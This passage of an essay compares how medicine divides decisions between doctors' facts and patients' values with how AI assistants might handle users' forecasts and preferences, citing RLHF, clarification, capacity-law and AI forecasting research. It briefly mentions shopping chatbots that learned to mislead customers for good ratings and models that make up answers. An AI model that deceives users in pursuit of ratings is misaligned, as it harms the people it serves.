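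Lang and Forré's approach drops the assumption of shared beliefs, and the same arithmetic would solve the drug case. If a system knew that the first patient expected a benefit of 8 from a 10% chance of a cure, it could divide 8 by 0.1 and find that she values the cure at 80. But it would have to know that she believed her chance was 10%. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to represent what people believe, and they show that the representation needn't match a person's own concepts exactly. Their work is theoretical, so we don't yet know how well this would work with real raters.

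### What raters think the system can do

People's ratings also depend on how competent they think a system is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly may prefer the cliff road. If the car learns to take that road but drives imperfectly, it may go over the edge.

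They proved that, in a simple setting, if the rater misjudges the value of an action by δ, the trained system's total reward falls short of the best it could have learned by at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ again discounts later steps. With δ at 1 and γ at 0.9, the shortfall is at most 10.

An experiment in a simulated grid with cliffs varied how often the system moved at random and how often the rater assumed it did. When half the system's moves were random, it scored −8.5 with a rater who assumed none were and −7.4 with a rater who knew the true rate. Accurate beliefs didn't always give the best result, though. When a tenth of its moves were random, the system scored 3.1 with a rater who assumed none were and 1.5 with one who knew the true rate.

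Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether they could change real people's ratings by changing their beliefs. One group watched a video of a self-driving car overtaking safely, a second watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. After excluding people who failed attention checks and balancing the groups, the researchers analysed 46 people in each group.

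People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe video (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If one person is picked at random from each group, the probability that the crash viewer is the more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the probability that the safe-video viewer is. Neither group differed significantly from people who had watched no video. The experiment therefore shows that beliefs about a system can affect ratings, but not that raters' usual beliefs mislead developers.

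Users' instructions to an assistant can contain the same kind of belief. Suppose the café owner tells her assistant to check with her before every supplier order. She might want to stay in control of her stock, or she might expect the assistant to get the quantities wrong. If it shows her that she approved 98 of its last 100 suggestions unchanged, she can decide whether she still wants to check each one. Dandekar and colleagues warn that such demonstrations become manipulative if they hide failures, so the assistant should also show her the two bad suggestions.

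### Asking about beliefs and wants separately

An assistant that can talk to the two patients can tell them apart more simply, by asking each one how likely a cure would have to be for the drug to be worth taking. The first patient should say about 12.5%, while the second would need to be practically certain of a cure. These answers don't depend on either patient's forecast, so the method works even if they and the assistant disagree completely about the drug. The assistant can then ask separately how likely they think a cure is.

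People don't always answer such questions consistently. Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of questions can change what people say about their own values, so the assistant should ask each question in more than one way and show people any of their answers that conflict.

Language models can also help people express wants they haven't put into words. Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had models interview people about subjects such as which articles they would like to read. The interviews were often more informative than instructions people had written themselves, and people said the interviews raised considerations they hadn't thought of.

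But every question takes up the user's time. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that asks a question only if the answer is likely to improve what it does enough to justify asking. REVOIR lists several things the user might mean and estimates how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the answers the user might give and estimates how much better it could do after hearing them.

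Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to recommend the drug to someone who is equally likely to be like the first patient or the second, and who will follow its advice. If the drug works 80% of the time, taking it is worth 54 to the first and −2 to the second, so recommending it without asking is worth 26 on average. Finding out which patient the person is like would raise this to 27, a gain of 1. If the drug works 20% of the time, taking it is worth 6 or −8. Recommending nothing is then better than recommending the drug without asking, and asking would gain 3 over recommending nothing. The assistant is equally unsure about the patient in both cases, so a system that asked questions just to reduce its uncertainty would treat the question as equally useful in both.

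Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR in a simulated kitchen, where an assistant prepared meals for users with unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model that earlier researchers had trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about six percentage points better than a system that always asked. In a separate test with ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked for clarification less when users could easily correct its answer afterwards. Ordinary reasoning models adapted less well, and GPT-5.4-mini rarely asked for clarification when its reasoning effort was set above "low".

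These tests used simulated users with definite wants, and REVOIR considers what a user might want but not what she might wrongly believe. If the first patient said "I don't want the drug", REVOIR could take this as a settled preference. To avoid that, each possibility on its list would have to include the user's forecast as well as her want, such as "values a cure highly but doubts the drug" or "has mild symptoms and trusts the drug".

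With that change, the assistant might not need to ask either patient anything. Suppose it knows that the drug works 80% of the time but can't tell which patient has just refused it. If it states the figure and leaves the choice to the patient, the first patient takes the drug and gains 54, while the second still refuses and loses nothing. The average gain is 27, as much as the assistant could achieve by learning exactly what each patient wanted. This result depends on the first patient believing the assistant's figure over her own.

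## What happened when medicine divided authority this way

Medical ethicists have recommended a version of this division of authority since the 1970s, with doctors supplying the facts and patients the values. Researchers have measured how well it works. Patients often keep their own forecast after a doctor has given them a more accurate one.

### From priests and engineers to shared decisions

In a 1972 essay, the ethicist Robert Veatch described four kinds of doctor. A "priestly" doctor tells patients what they ought to do, and an "engineering" doctor gives them the facts and carries out whatever they choose. A "collegial" doctor treats patients as friends with the same goals, which Veatch thought was rarely realistic. He preferred a "contractual" doctor, who agrees with the patient on what matters and leaves the important choices to the patient. Saint Joseph's University's *Doctor Patient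 Relationship, Part II* explains that this agreement lets the doctor make the small decisions of daily care without asking about each one. The café owner needs a similar arrangement with an assistant that orders her milk.

Veatch objected to priestly doctors because knowing a lot about medicine doesn't make anyone an expert on how other people should live. But he didn't think engineering doctors could supply pure facts, since they have to decide which facts are worth finding and reporting.

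Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel proposed another four models in 1992. The paternalistic doctor decides for the patient's benefit, and the informative doctor supplies facts so that the patient can decide. The interpretive doctor also helps patients work out what they want. The deliberative doctor also discusses which health-related values are worth pursuing, and may persuade patients but not pressure them.

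The informative model is the closest to this split. It assumes that patients know their values and lack only information. The Emanuels criticised it for making no allowance for people who are unsure what they want or might change their minds on reflection. They favoured the deliberative model, but a chatbot that followed it would be more willing to argue about values than OpenAI wants its models to be.

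Most doctors now call the ideal "shared decision-making", but it is still uncommon in practice, according to Elwyn, Gulbrandsen and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Decision-Making. A Primer for Clinicians*. Doctors are short of time, and some wrongly think the phrase means sharing their own opinion with the patient. Patients may also not want to take part in the decision. Elwyn and colleagues contrast a 35-year-old researcher with breast cancer, who wants to preserve her fertility and expects to make her own choices, with a 77-year-old pensioner with lung cancer, who reads with difficulty and might prefer guidance. They advise doctors to invite patients to take part and to promise not to leave them alone with a hard decision.

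### Choosing between two operations

The split works best for preference-sensitive decisions, in which no option is medically superior but the options differ in ways patients care about. For example, a woman with early breast cancer can often choose between a mastectomy, which removes the whole breast, and a lumpectomy, which removes the tumour and some surrounding tissue and is normally followed by radiotherapy.

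Bernard Fisher and colleagues (2002) followed 1,851 women randomly assigned to a mastectomy, a lumpectomy alone or a lumpectomy with radiotherapy. After 20 years, 46% or 47% of the women in each group were alive. Cancer had come back in the same breast in 14% of the women who had a lumpectomy with radiotherapy and 39% of those who had a lumpectomy alone.

When two breast cancer treatments have equal survival rates, survival cancels out of an expected-utility calculation. The choice then depends on how much the woman minds losing a breast, going through weeks of radiotherapy or risking a second operation, and a surgeon can't look that up.

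Patients may not need to know much to get the operation that suits them. *Measuring decision quality* describes a survey of 440 women who had recently had breast cancer. They scored 35 percentage points lower than 88 healthcare providers on a test of relevant facts, yet 89% of the women received a treatment that matched their goals. However, the women reported their goals after treatment, so some may have come to prefer the treatment they received.

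### Patients who expect a cure

Decisions about advanced cancer depend much more on forecasts. In *Relationship Between Cancer Patients' Predictions of Prognosis and Their Treatment Preferences* (1998), Weeks, Cook and colleagues studied 917 adults with advanced lung cancer, or with colon cancer that had spread to the liver, at five American hospitals. Patients and doctors estimated the patient's chance of living six months, and patients said whether they preferred treatment to extend life or to relieve pain and discomfort.

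The doctors' estimates were quite accurate, but the patients were too hopeful. Patients who thought they would live at least six months had 2.6 times the odds of favouring life-extending treatment, compared with those who saw at least a 10% chance that they wouldn't. If half of the less hopeful patients had favoured it, for example, about 72% of the more hopeful ones would have. Patients who wanted life-extending treatment were more likely to get aggressive care, but they lived no longer than similar patients who didn't want it.

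This fits the idea that mistaken forecasts lead people to choose treatments they wouldn't otherwise want. But being determined to fight an illness could also make people too optimistic about their chances. *Prognostic Awareness and Discussions of Incurability*, a later study of 144 lung cancer patients, found a similar pattern. Patients with an accurate view of their prognosis had 0.39 times the odds of preferring life-prolonging treatment, but the difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for factors such as age, education and depression.

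Weeks, Catalano and colleagues (2012), in *Patients' Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer*, surveyed 1,193 people who had chosen chemotherapy for lung or colorectal cancer that had already spread at diagnosis. Chemotherapy can extend such patients' lives by weeks or months, but it can't cure them. Interviewers asked patients how likely they had thought a cure was after talking to their doctors. An answer other than "not at all likely" came from 69% of those with lung cancer and 81% of those with colorectal cancer. These figures include people who answered "a little likely" or "don't know". Some patients may also have understood that they couldn't be cured but not wanted to say so to a stranger.

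The mistake matters because earlier research had found that many such patients would accept toxic treatment for even a 1% chance of a cure, but would refuse it if it could only extend their lives, even substantially. A doctor who accepted such a patient's choice without checking her forecast could give her months of side effects that she would have refused had she known the treatment couldn't cure her.

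Patients who rated their doctors' communication most highly were also more likely to be mistaken or unsure about a cure. This was true of 74% of lung cancer patients and 85% of colorectal cancer patients who gave a perfect score, compared with 61% and 72% of those who scored their doctors below 80 out of 100. Weeks and colleagues had no recordings of the consultations, so they couldn't tell whether patients liked doctors who gave them false hope or whether hopeful patients gave more generous ratings. Either way, rewarding doctors for high scores might discourage frankness, much as immediate ratings rewarded the shopping chatbots for misleading customers.

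Many patients also don't realise that they disagree with their doctors. The ASCO Post, a newspaper for cancer specialists, reported on a study by Robert Gramling and colleagues in which 68% of 236 patients with advanced cancer gave a different prognosis from their oncologist's, nearly always a more hopeful one. Only about one in ten of those patients knew that their oncologist thought differently. So a doctor who hears no objection to a forecast can't assume that the patient agrees with it. The same is true of an assistant that tells the café owner about the 30% and gets the reply "OK, thanks."

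Some patients don't want to hear their prognosis. In *Characteristics of patients with advanced cancer preferring not to know prognosis*, 25% of 522 patients didn't want even a general estimate of how long they would live, and 31% didn't want to know their risk of dying within a year. Respecting this preference is consistent with this division of authority, because whether to hear bad news is the patient's decision. But the doctor should ask each patient, since most did want to know.

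### What decision aids change

A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that applies this division by setting out the options and their likely results and helping people work out what matters to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a Cochrane review, combined 209 randomised trials involving 107,698 participants and 71 different decisions.

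| Outcome | Effect compared with usual care | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | 107 |
| Accurate view of the risks | 1.94 times as many people | 25 |
| Informed choice that fits the person's values | 1.75 times as many people | 21 |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as many people | 21 |
| Regret about the decision | No clear difference | 22 |

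The reviewers had high confidence in most of these results but only moderate confidence in the one about values. Even if that result is right, many people who use an aid still don't make an informed choice that fits their values. If 30% would have made such a choice without an aid, about 53% would with one. The aids added only about a minute and a half to a consultation when doctors used them during it, and made no clear difference to its length when patients used them beforehand.

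Regret is a poor measure of whether someone was well advised, because a patient who never hears about an alternative may never regret missing it. The result on regret is therefore less disappointing than it looks. *Patients' Preferences Matter* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012), a report for the King's Fund, a British health think tank, describes Susan, a 78-year-old with heart failure whose surgeon insisted on a mastectomy. She later spoke to a friend of the same age who had taken hormone therapy instead, expecting to die of something else before her cancer caused trouble. Susan's regret was most intense after that conversation.

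One British trial separated the effect of giving people facts from the effect of asking what they want. Kennedy and colleagues (2002) studied women with heavy menstrual bleeding. Some received information about treatments, and others received the information and then an interview about their preferences. The hysterectomy rate was 48% with usual care, 48% with information alone and 38% with information and an interview. Information changed these women's decisions only when someone also helped them relate it to what they cared about. An assistant that reads out the register and then drafts the café owner's letter might likewise omit the more useful step, which is asking what the owner wants.

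### Doctors' guesses about what patients want

Mulley and colleagues argue that doctors are much better at diagnosing diseases than at working out what patients want. They report figures from a 2010 study by Clara Lee and colleagues, in which doctors believed 71% of breast cancer patients would rate keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% did. Doctors also thought 96% of patients considering chemotherapy would give top priority to living as long as possible, but 59% did.

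This strongly supports asking patients instead of guessing. But it is less clear how often such misjudgements lead to the wrong treatment, because surgeons who misjudge patients in general can still listen to the one they are treating. That may help explain why 89% of the women in the survey of breast cancer patients received a treatment that matched their goals.

Mulley and colleagues also want doctors to make a "preference diagnosis", meaning an inference about what a patient would choose if fully informed. This resembles Harsanyi's test of a person's true preferences and has the same weakness, since a doctor could mistake their own view for the patient's. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012), a shorter article based on the report, includes some safeguards, telling doctors not to ask themselves what they would do in the patient's place and to treat data on what similar patients want as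 a starting point for a conversation. If a well-informed patient makes a choice that fits her stated priorities, the doctor no longer needs to infer what she would choose. If the choice seems inconsistent with those priorities, the doctor should point this out and encourage her to think further.

### Goals from patients, treatments from doctors

The physician Muriel Gillick thought that shared decision-making made sense in principle but wasn't working because doctors didn't do it properly. She proposed that patients state their goals and doctors choose the treatment. *Shared decision-making for older adults with cardiovascular disease* (Backman, Levine and colleagues, 2019) discusses her proposal alongside the cases of two patients for whom goals were clearly the right place to start.

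Both patients had severe narrowing of the heart's aortic valve, and doctors could offer each a replacement valve delivered through a catheter. A 92-year-old musician wanted to live longer and keep working, so he had the procedure. His kidneys failed afterwards and he needed dialysis, but he kept writing and producing music until he died at 94, and he reported a good quality of life. A 95-year-old woman told her doctors that she most wanted to get back to her home, her plants and her sun room. Her family was eager for her to get the new valve, but she went home with hospice care.

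Goals don't always settle the matter so neatly. Suppose an operation would give a patient three more years but has a 50% chance of leaving her on dialysis throughout, while without it she would live for two years and avoid dialysis. If she values a year on dialysis at d times an ordinary year, the operation is worth

0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 3 × d = 1.5 + 1.5d

ordinary years, which is better than two if d is above one third. A patient who has said only that she wants more good years hasn't told her doctor what d is. If the doctor chooses the treatment anyway, the doctor's own view of dialysis decides the matter.

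Robert McNutt, another critic whom Backman and colleagues discuss, therefore took the opposite position from Gillick. He argued that only the patient knows whether a benefit is worth its side effects, so doctor and patient can share information, but the patient must make the decision alone. His argument is convincing for a choice like this one. Gillick's approach makes more sense for decisions without this kind of trade-off, such as which of two equivalent drugs to prescribe, or for patients who ask the doctor to choose.

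### How good the doctors' facts are

Both approaches assume that doctors have reliable facts to give. Brown (2025), in *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy*, accepts that doctors usually know more medicine than their patients, but thinks people overestimate the difference. In studies that asked doctors three simple numerical questions, such as converting a percentage into a number out of 1,000, between 28% and 40% got at least one wrong. Many also misjudge how likely someone with a positive screening test is to have the disease.

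Doctors sometimes learn the facts in a misleading form. Suppose a screening programme cuts deaths from a cancer from 4 in 1,000 people to 3 in 1,000, but leads another 5 in 1,000 to have needless surgery. A leaflet could truthfully describe this as a 25% fall in deaths and a 0.5% risk of unnecessary surgery. The benefit sounds fifty times as large as the harm, although five people have a needless operation for every death avoided. Brown notes that journals and leaflets often give benefits as relative changes and harms as absolute risks in this way.

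Brown also doubts that doctors supply only facts and patients only values. Clinical trials involve inductive risk, as the dioxin research did, and doctors may tolerate more or less risk than their patients do. The resulting value judgements can influence a doctor's recommendation without the doctor or the patient noticing.

In one British case, a doctor's values determined which facts a patient heard. Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes, faced a risk of about 9% to 10% that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her doctor didn't mention it because she expected that Montgomery, if told, would ask for a caesarean, which the doctor thought was not in her interest. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was left with cerebral palsy. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court found for Montgomery and based the duty to disclose on what patients care about rather than on what the doctor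 thinks best. It held that doctors must tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant, or that the doctor should realise matters to this particular patient.

Brown's remedies include better training in statistics, second opinions and more humility about medical knowledge. She also recommends "teach-back", in which the doctor asks patients to explain in their own words what they have heard. Teach-back would reveal many of the disagreements that Gramling's patients didn't know about.

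Her critique shows that doctors often do their half of the division badly, but it doesn't show that patients would forecast better. She concedes that even a patient who knows all these weaknesses will usually do better to rely on a doctor's knowledge than on her own.

### When a patient loses the authority to decide

In medicine, patients who fail to grasp the facts can lose the right to decide. Doctors call the ability to make a particular decision "capacity". *Premature consent and patient duties* (Rebera and Dimitriou, 2021) lists its four usual components, which come from the work of Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso. Patients must be able to communicate a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate their situation and its likely consequences, and reason with the information.

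A 1978 court case in Tennessee shows how understanding differs from appreciation. Doctors wanted to amputate the gangrenous feet of Mary Northern, who was 72. She was lucid on most subjects but insisted that her feet were black because of soot or dirt. The court found that she lacked capacity, but said it would have respected her refusal if she had recognised the condition of her feet and preferred death to losing them.

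The English case concerned a man known as C, who had paranoid schizophrenia and believed he had been a famous doctor. A surgeon told him he had only a 15% chance of survival unless his leg was amputated below the knee. C understood that he might die but refused, and accepted other treatment instead. In a judgment reported in 1994, the court upheld his refusal, and he survived. His delusions hadn't stopped him from understanding and weighing what the surgeon told him about his foot.

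English law now has an explicit rule that an unwise decision doesn't by itself show a lack of capacity. A diagnosis doesn't show it either. In Grisso and Appelbaum (1995), about half of the patients hospitalized with schizophrenia performed adequately on all three abilities measured.

The café owner is much more like C than like Mary Northern. She has heard that 30% of similar cafés last, can explain what that means and thinks hers will do better. Some ethicists would say that she isn't properly informed until she believes the figure. Rebera and Dimitriou discuss J. K. Davis's version of this view, which distinguishes patients who *have been* informed, because a doctor told them something and they understood it, from patients who *are* informed, because they also believe it. Davis had in mind people who make up their minds using an unreliable website and don't change them when a doctor corrects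 them.

Rebera and Dimitriou reply that patients don't lose capacity by holding a false belief on a question where reasonable people could disagree, and that sensible people sometimes trust the wrong source. Patients with such beliefs can therefore generally refuse a good treatment, though Rebera and Dimitriou think they fail in a duty to discuss the decision in good faith. They also accept the common view that a doctor may refuse to provide a treatment that isn't medically justified, even if the patient demands it.

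### Binding oneself before an illness returns

Commitments face a severe test in psychiatry. Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder knows from experience that she spends her savings and refuses help when manic. While well, she signs a document asking her doctors to admit her to hospital if she goes three nights without sleep and starts making large purchases, even if she objects at the time. Ethicists call this a self-binding directive or a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas to be released.

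An ordinary advance directive takes effect when a patient loses capacity. The difficult case for self-binding comes earlier, when the woman has bought a car she can't afford but could still pass a capacity assessment. Her doctors must either obey her present refusal, in which case the directive fails at the moment she wrote it for, or follow the directive and detain someone who may be competent to refuse. The Netherlands has had a law on self-binding directives since 2008. It requires patients to describe the circumstances in which they want treatment, and a court has to approve compulsory treatment.

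Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) analysed written answers from 565 people with bipolar disorder in the UK, and 82% endorsed self-binding directives. Most supporters said their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. In Marušić and Schwenkler's terms, they regard a manic refusal as more like the warm bed than the injured ankle, because they made the plan to withstand such refusals.

Researchers have better evidence on outcomes for directives that record a patient's wishes without binding the patient. In a French trial, Aurélie Tinland and colleagues (2022) offered people with serious mental illness help in writing such a directive from a peer worker, someone with experience of mental illness. Over the following year, 27% of this group had a compulsory admission, compared with 40% of the control group. The trial doesn't show whether overriding people as they had earlier instructed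 benefits them, but planning ahead seems to make force less necessary.

I think the Dutch arrangement is defensible because the patient chooses the warning signs and someone other than her psychiatrist has to agree that the conditions have been met. An assistant enforcing the café owner's social media block has no court to consult. It can hold her to a half-hour wait that she chose on Monday, since a mistake there would do her little harm, but it shouldn't freeze her bank account based on its own reading of her mood.

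### Values built into software

Software can unintentionally bring back the priestly doctor. In *Computer knows best?*, McDougall (2019) examined Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. She argued that if a system's value judgements are fixed and hidden, patients may lose their say in what the treatment is for. For instance, a program that ranked treatments by how long patients live would do so even for the 95-year-old who wanted to go home to her plants. McDougall called for "value-flexible" systems that respond to each patient's goals and help doctors discuss them.

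Most tests of Watson couldn't reveal this problem because they compared its recommendations with doctors' recommendations. In one Indian study of 638 breast cancer cases, S. P. Somashekhar and colleagues (2018) found that Watson agreed with a panel of specialists 93% of the time. That doesn't show that its recommendations matched what patients wanted, especially if doctors misjudge patients' priorities as badly as Mulley and colleagues report. IBM sold much of its health data business in 2022, after reports of poor recommendations and disappointing sales.

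Later systems have brought in patients' values at different points. *Beyond pros and cons* (Yu, Ke and colleagues, 2019) describes MyDiabetesPlan, a website that helps people with diabetes choose a goal, such as avoiding a stroke, and then ways to pursue it. The program ranks the goals by clinical risks and what the patient cares about, such as staying active outdoors. Patients can choose any goal on the list, but the designers decided how much each factor counts, so the ranking partly reflects the designers' values. Some of the patients Yu and colleagues interviewed distinguished wanting a result from being willing to do what it takes, which is a reason to ask about both.

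Prakash Jayakumar and colleagues (2021) tested a decision aid for people considering a knee replacement. It asked about their preferences and used machine learning to estimate how much each person would benefit from surgery. In a randomised trial with 129 patients, those who used the aid made better-quality decisions than those who received only educational material, and they reported better knee function a few months later. The aid didn't significantly change how many had surgery. It is close to what McDougall wanted, although it is hard to tell from one trial this small whether the forecasts or the questions about preferences contributed more to the results.

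General language models are more flexible about values, so whoever writes their instructions can change their advice. Kun-Hsing Yu, Arjun Manrai and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 whether a boy should receive growth hormone. The model supported treatment when they asked it to act as his doctor and opposed it when they asked it to act for his insurer. This is a risk because a family that sees only the answer wouldn't know whose priorities it served.

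### Predicting the wishes of someone who can't speak

An unconscious patient can't state a preference, so doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. Relatives often get this wrong. David Shalowitz and colleagues (2006) combined 16 studies that asked patients about imaginary medical situations and asked relatives or other chosen representatives to predict the patients' answers. The predictions were right 68% of the time.

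Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would use surveys to estimate what someone of the patient's age, background and beliefs would choose. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues suggested training a language model on the patient's own writing, such as emails and social media posts, to make the prediction more personal.

Critics object that deciding a patient's treatment by what similar people want is disrespectful, even if the prediction is accurate, because she might have had her own reasons for choosing differently. Defenders reply that she can no longer give her reasons, and that a relative who guesses wrong a third of the time doesn't respect them either. The personal version partly addresses the objection by using her own words, but those words may reflect how she came across in public more than what she would want at the end of her life.

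Both sides also have to account for patients who care who decides. Christina Puchalski and colleagues (2000) asked seriously ill and elderly patients whether, if they lost the capacity to decide, doctors should follow their stated wishes about resuscitation or their family and doctor should decide. More than 70% preferred to leave it to their family and doctor. Replacing a relative with a more accurate program would override these patients' choice.

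There is little evidence yet that such programs would be accurate enough to rely on. When Peng and Toubia's team tested digital twins, the twins' answers correlated only weakly with those of the people they imitated. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* also warns that preferences about imaginary illnesses are of doubtful value, because people's priorities can change when they become seriously ill. A family could reasonably consider a program's prediction, especially if they have no idea what the patient wanted, but I don't think it should overrule them.

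The argument for predicting what someone wants is much weaker when the person can answer. The assistant should ask the café owner if she is awake when a supplier's offer is about to expire. If she is asleep, it may have to guess what she'd want, and it should prefer an option she can undo in the morning.

### What a general assistant can borrow

Teach-back is easy to adapt. After telling the café owner about the register, the assistant can ask, "What do you think your chances are now?" If she still says 80%, they both know they disagree, and the assistant can ask what she knows that isn't in the register. Her answer might be evidence, like the hospital contract, or just a good feeling about the place.

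The assistant can also copy the interviewers in the menstrual bleeding trial by asking the user what she would gain and lose under each option, instead of only supplying figures. Like Elwyn and colleagues' doctors, it should let her decline to choose. If she says, "You pick the accounting software," the assistant can ask what she needs the software to do and then pick, but she keeps the right to make the decision herself.

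An assistant doesn't have a doctor's power to declare that someone lacks capacity. A psychiatrist can examine the patient in person, talk to her family and look at her records, and the patient can challenge the finding in court. An assistant has only a few messages to go on, and the user has no comparable way to challenge its judgment. Signs of mania can justify a short delay, as in the Iceland case, but they don't justify taking over the user's affairs.

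The doctor's right to refuse useless treatment doesn't transfer easily to an AI assistant either. Doctors control access to prescription drugs and surgery, and their profession sets standards for when those are justified. No profession sets standards for when people may resign, so an assistant that refused to write the café owner's letter because it disagreed with her forecast would be claiming an authority that nobody had given it.

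When a user asks about her own treatment, the assistant can do more good by helping her prepare for her appointment than by trying to replace it. Suppose a woman with advanced bowel cancer asks it for the side effects of the chemotherapy she says will cure her. It could first ask what her oncologist has told her the treatment is for, and whether she wants to talk about her outlook. If she does, it can explain that chemotherapy for cancer that has spread usually aims to extend life or relieve symptoms, and that her oncologist can say whether her case is different. It can then help her write down what she would and wouldn't go through for a few more months of life, and put "Can this cure me?" at the top of her questions for the appointment.

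## Whether AI forecasts deserve more weight than the user's, and whether assistants stand by them

Checking a user's forecast helps her only if the assistant forecasts better than she does and keeps to its estimate when she objects without new evidence. Suppose the café has been open for a year and the hospital next door is deciding whether to renew its contract for staff lunches. The owner is considering a bigger oven, which would earn her £9,000 if the hospital renews and lose her £11,000 if it doesn't. On average, she gains from buying it only if the chance of renewal is above 55%. She puts that chance at 80%. The assistant, which has read the hospital's budget and looked up how often hospitals renew similar contracts, puts it at 40%.

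### How well AI systems forecast

The best AI systems now predict public events about as accurately as the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. Its questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so no system can have had access to the answers.

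Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). AI systems had caught up in May on questions generated from data such as share prices. By July, Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms, which more often require judgement about one-off events. This was sooner than the institute's earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had predicted, with its central estimate of November 2026 for parity.

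The institute acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. Superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that they worked largely alone and seldom updated their predictions, although they normally do better in teams. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but these criticisms are fair.

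Good Judgment also points out that an AI system can score well by copying prediction markets. When ForecastBench showed GPT-4.5 the market prices, its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994. Copying a good market is a sensible way to forecast an election, but there is no market to copy for the café's lunch contract.

The forecasting platform Metaculus makes copying harder. It pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

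100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

using the probabilities that each team gave to what actually happened. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −1.25 means about 1% less.

| Season | Bots' average score | Statistically significant win for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
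| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The professionals still did better on 64% of the questions in spring 2026, but when the bots won, they often won by a larger margin. In the summer, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in August in a Metaculus contest where people and bots competed directly. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

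Most of these systems are specialised. They search for news, make several forecasts and combine them. In spring 2026, the best bot that used a general model with Metaculus's standard prompt came 18th out of 173. The blogger Scott Alexander estimates that general models are about six months behind specialised ones. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), he expects them to match top human forecasters by the end of the year.

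The café owner only needs an assistant that forecasts better than she does, even if it falls short of a superforecaster. In 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5 still trailed superforecasters. By then, leading models had already overtaken the median forecast from the general public. So she would do well to start from the assistant's figure for the price of coffee beans next spring.

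### Calibration and guessing

To decide about the oven, she has to compare the assistant's percentage with 55%, so the assistant must be well calibrated. An assistant could be good at telling likely renewals from unlikely ones and still give percentages that are much too high or too low.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) found a large gap between these two abilities. A leading model estimated its chance of solving each of 87 open mathematical conjectures and then attempted them. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved only nine, or about 10%. Its Brier score was 0.35, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. Its ranking was more useful. When a problem it solved was compared with one it didn't, it had rated the solved one higher about 71% of the time.

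That model could help a mathematician choose which conjecture to give it first. The café owner could use a badly calibrated assistant to choose which of two contracts to bid for, but not to decide whether 40% is below her turning point. Open conjectures are far harder than most things users ask about, so the gap may be smaller on other questions. The result applies most directly to an assistant's forecasts of its own work, such as whether it will finish reconciling her receipts tonight.

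Users also can't assume that the most accurate model is the best calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models' stated confidence with their results on 200 questions. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better than older ones. Two models beat the human tester.

A model that knows a lot may still guess when it doesn't know an answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in tests of factual accuracy. But accuracy counts only right answers, so a model that makes up an answer when it doesn't know can score as well as one that admits it doesn't know.

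These questions were about facts, not forecasts, but an assistant needs facts to make a forecast. If it invented the renewal rate for hospital contracts, its 40% estimate would be worthless, and the owner couldn't tell from the number alone. She should ask which contracts the assistant looked up. If it found only three, it should tell her.

### What the user knows and the assistant doesn't

Benchmarks mostly test forecasts of public events, because researchers can check the outcomes, but users often ask about their own lives. An employee who wonders whether her manager will approve a sabbatical has watched the manager deal with colleagues for years. A man with a new pain in his stomach knows how it differs from the pain he usually gets. A freelancer knows which of her clients pay late. Evidence that a system predicts oil prices as well as a superforecaster doesn't show that it can predict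 what will happen in these users' lives better than they can.

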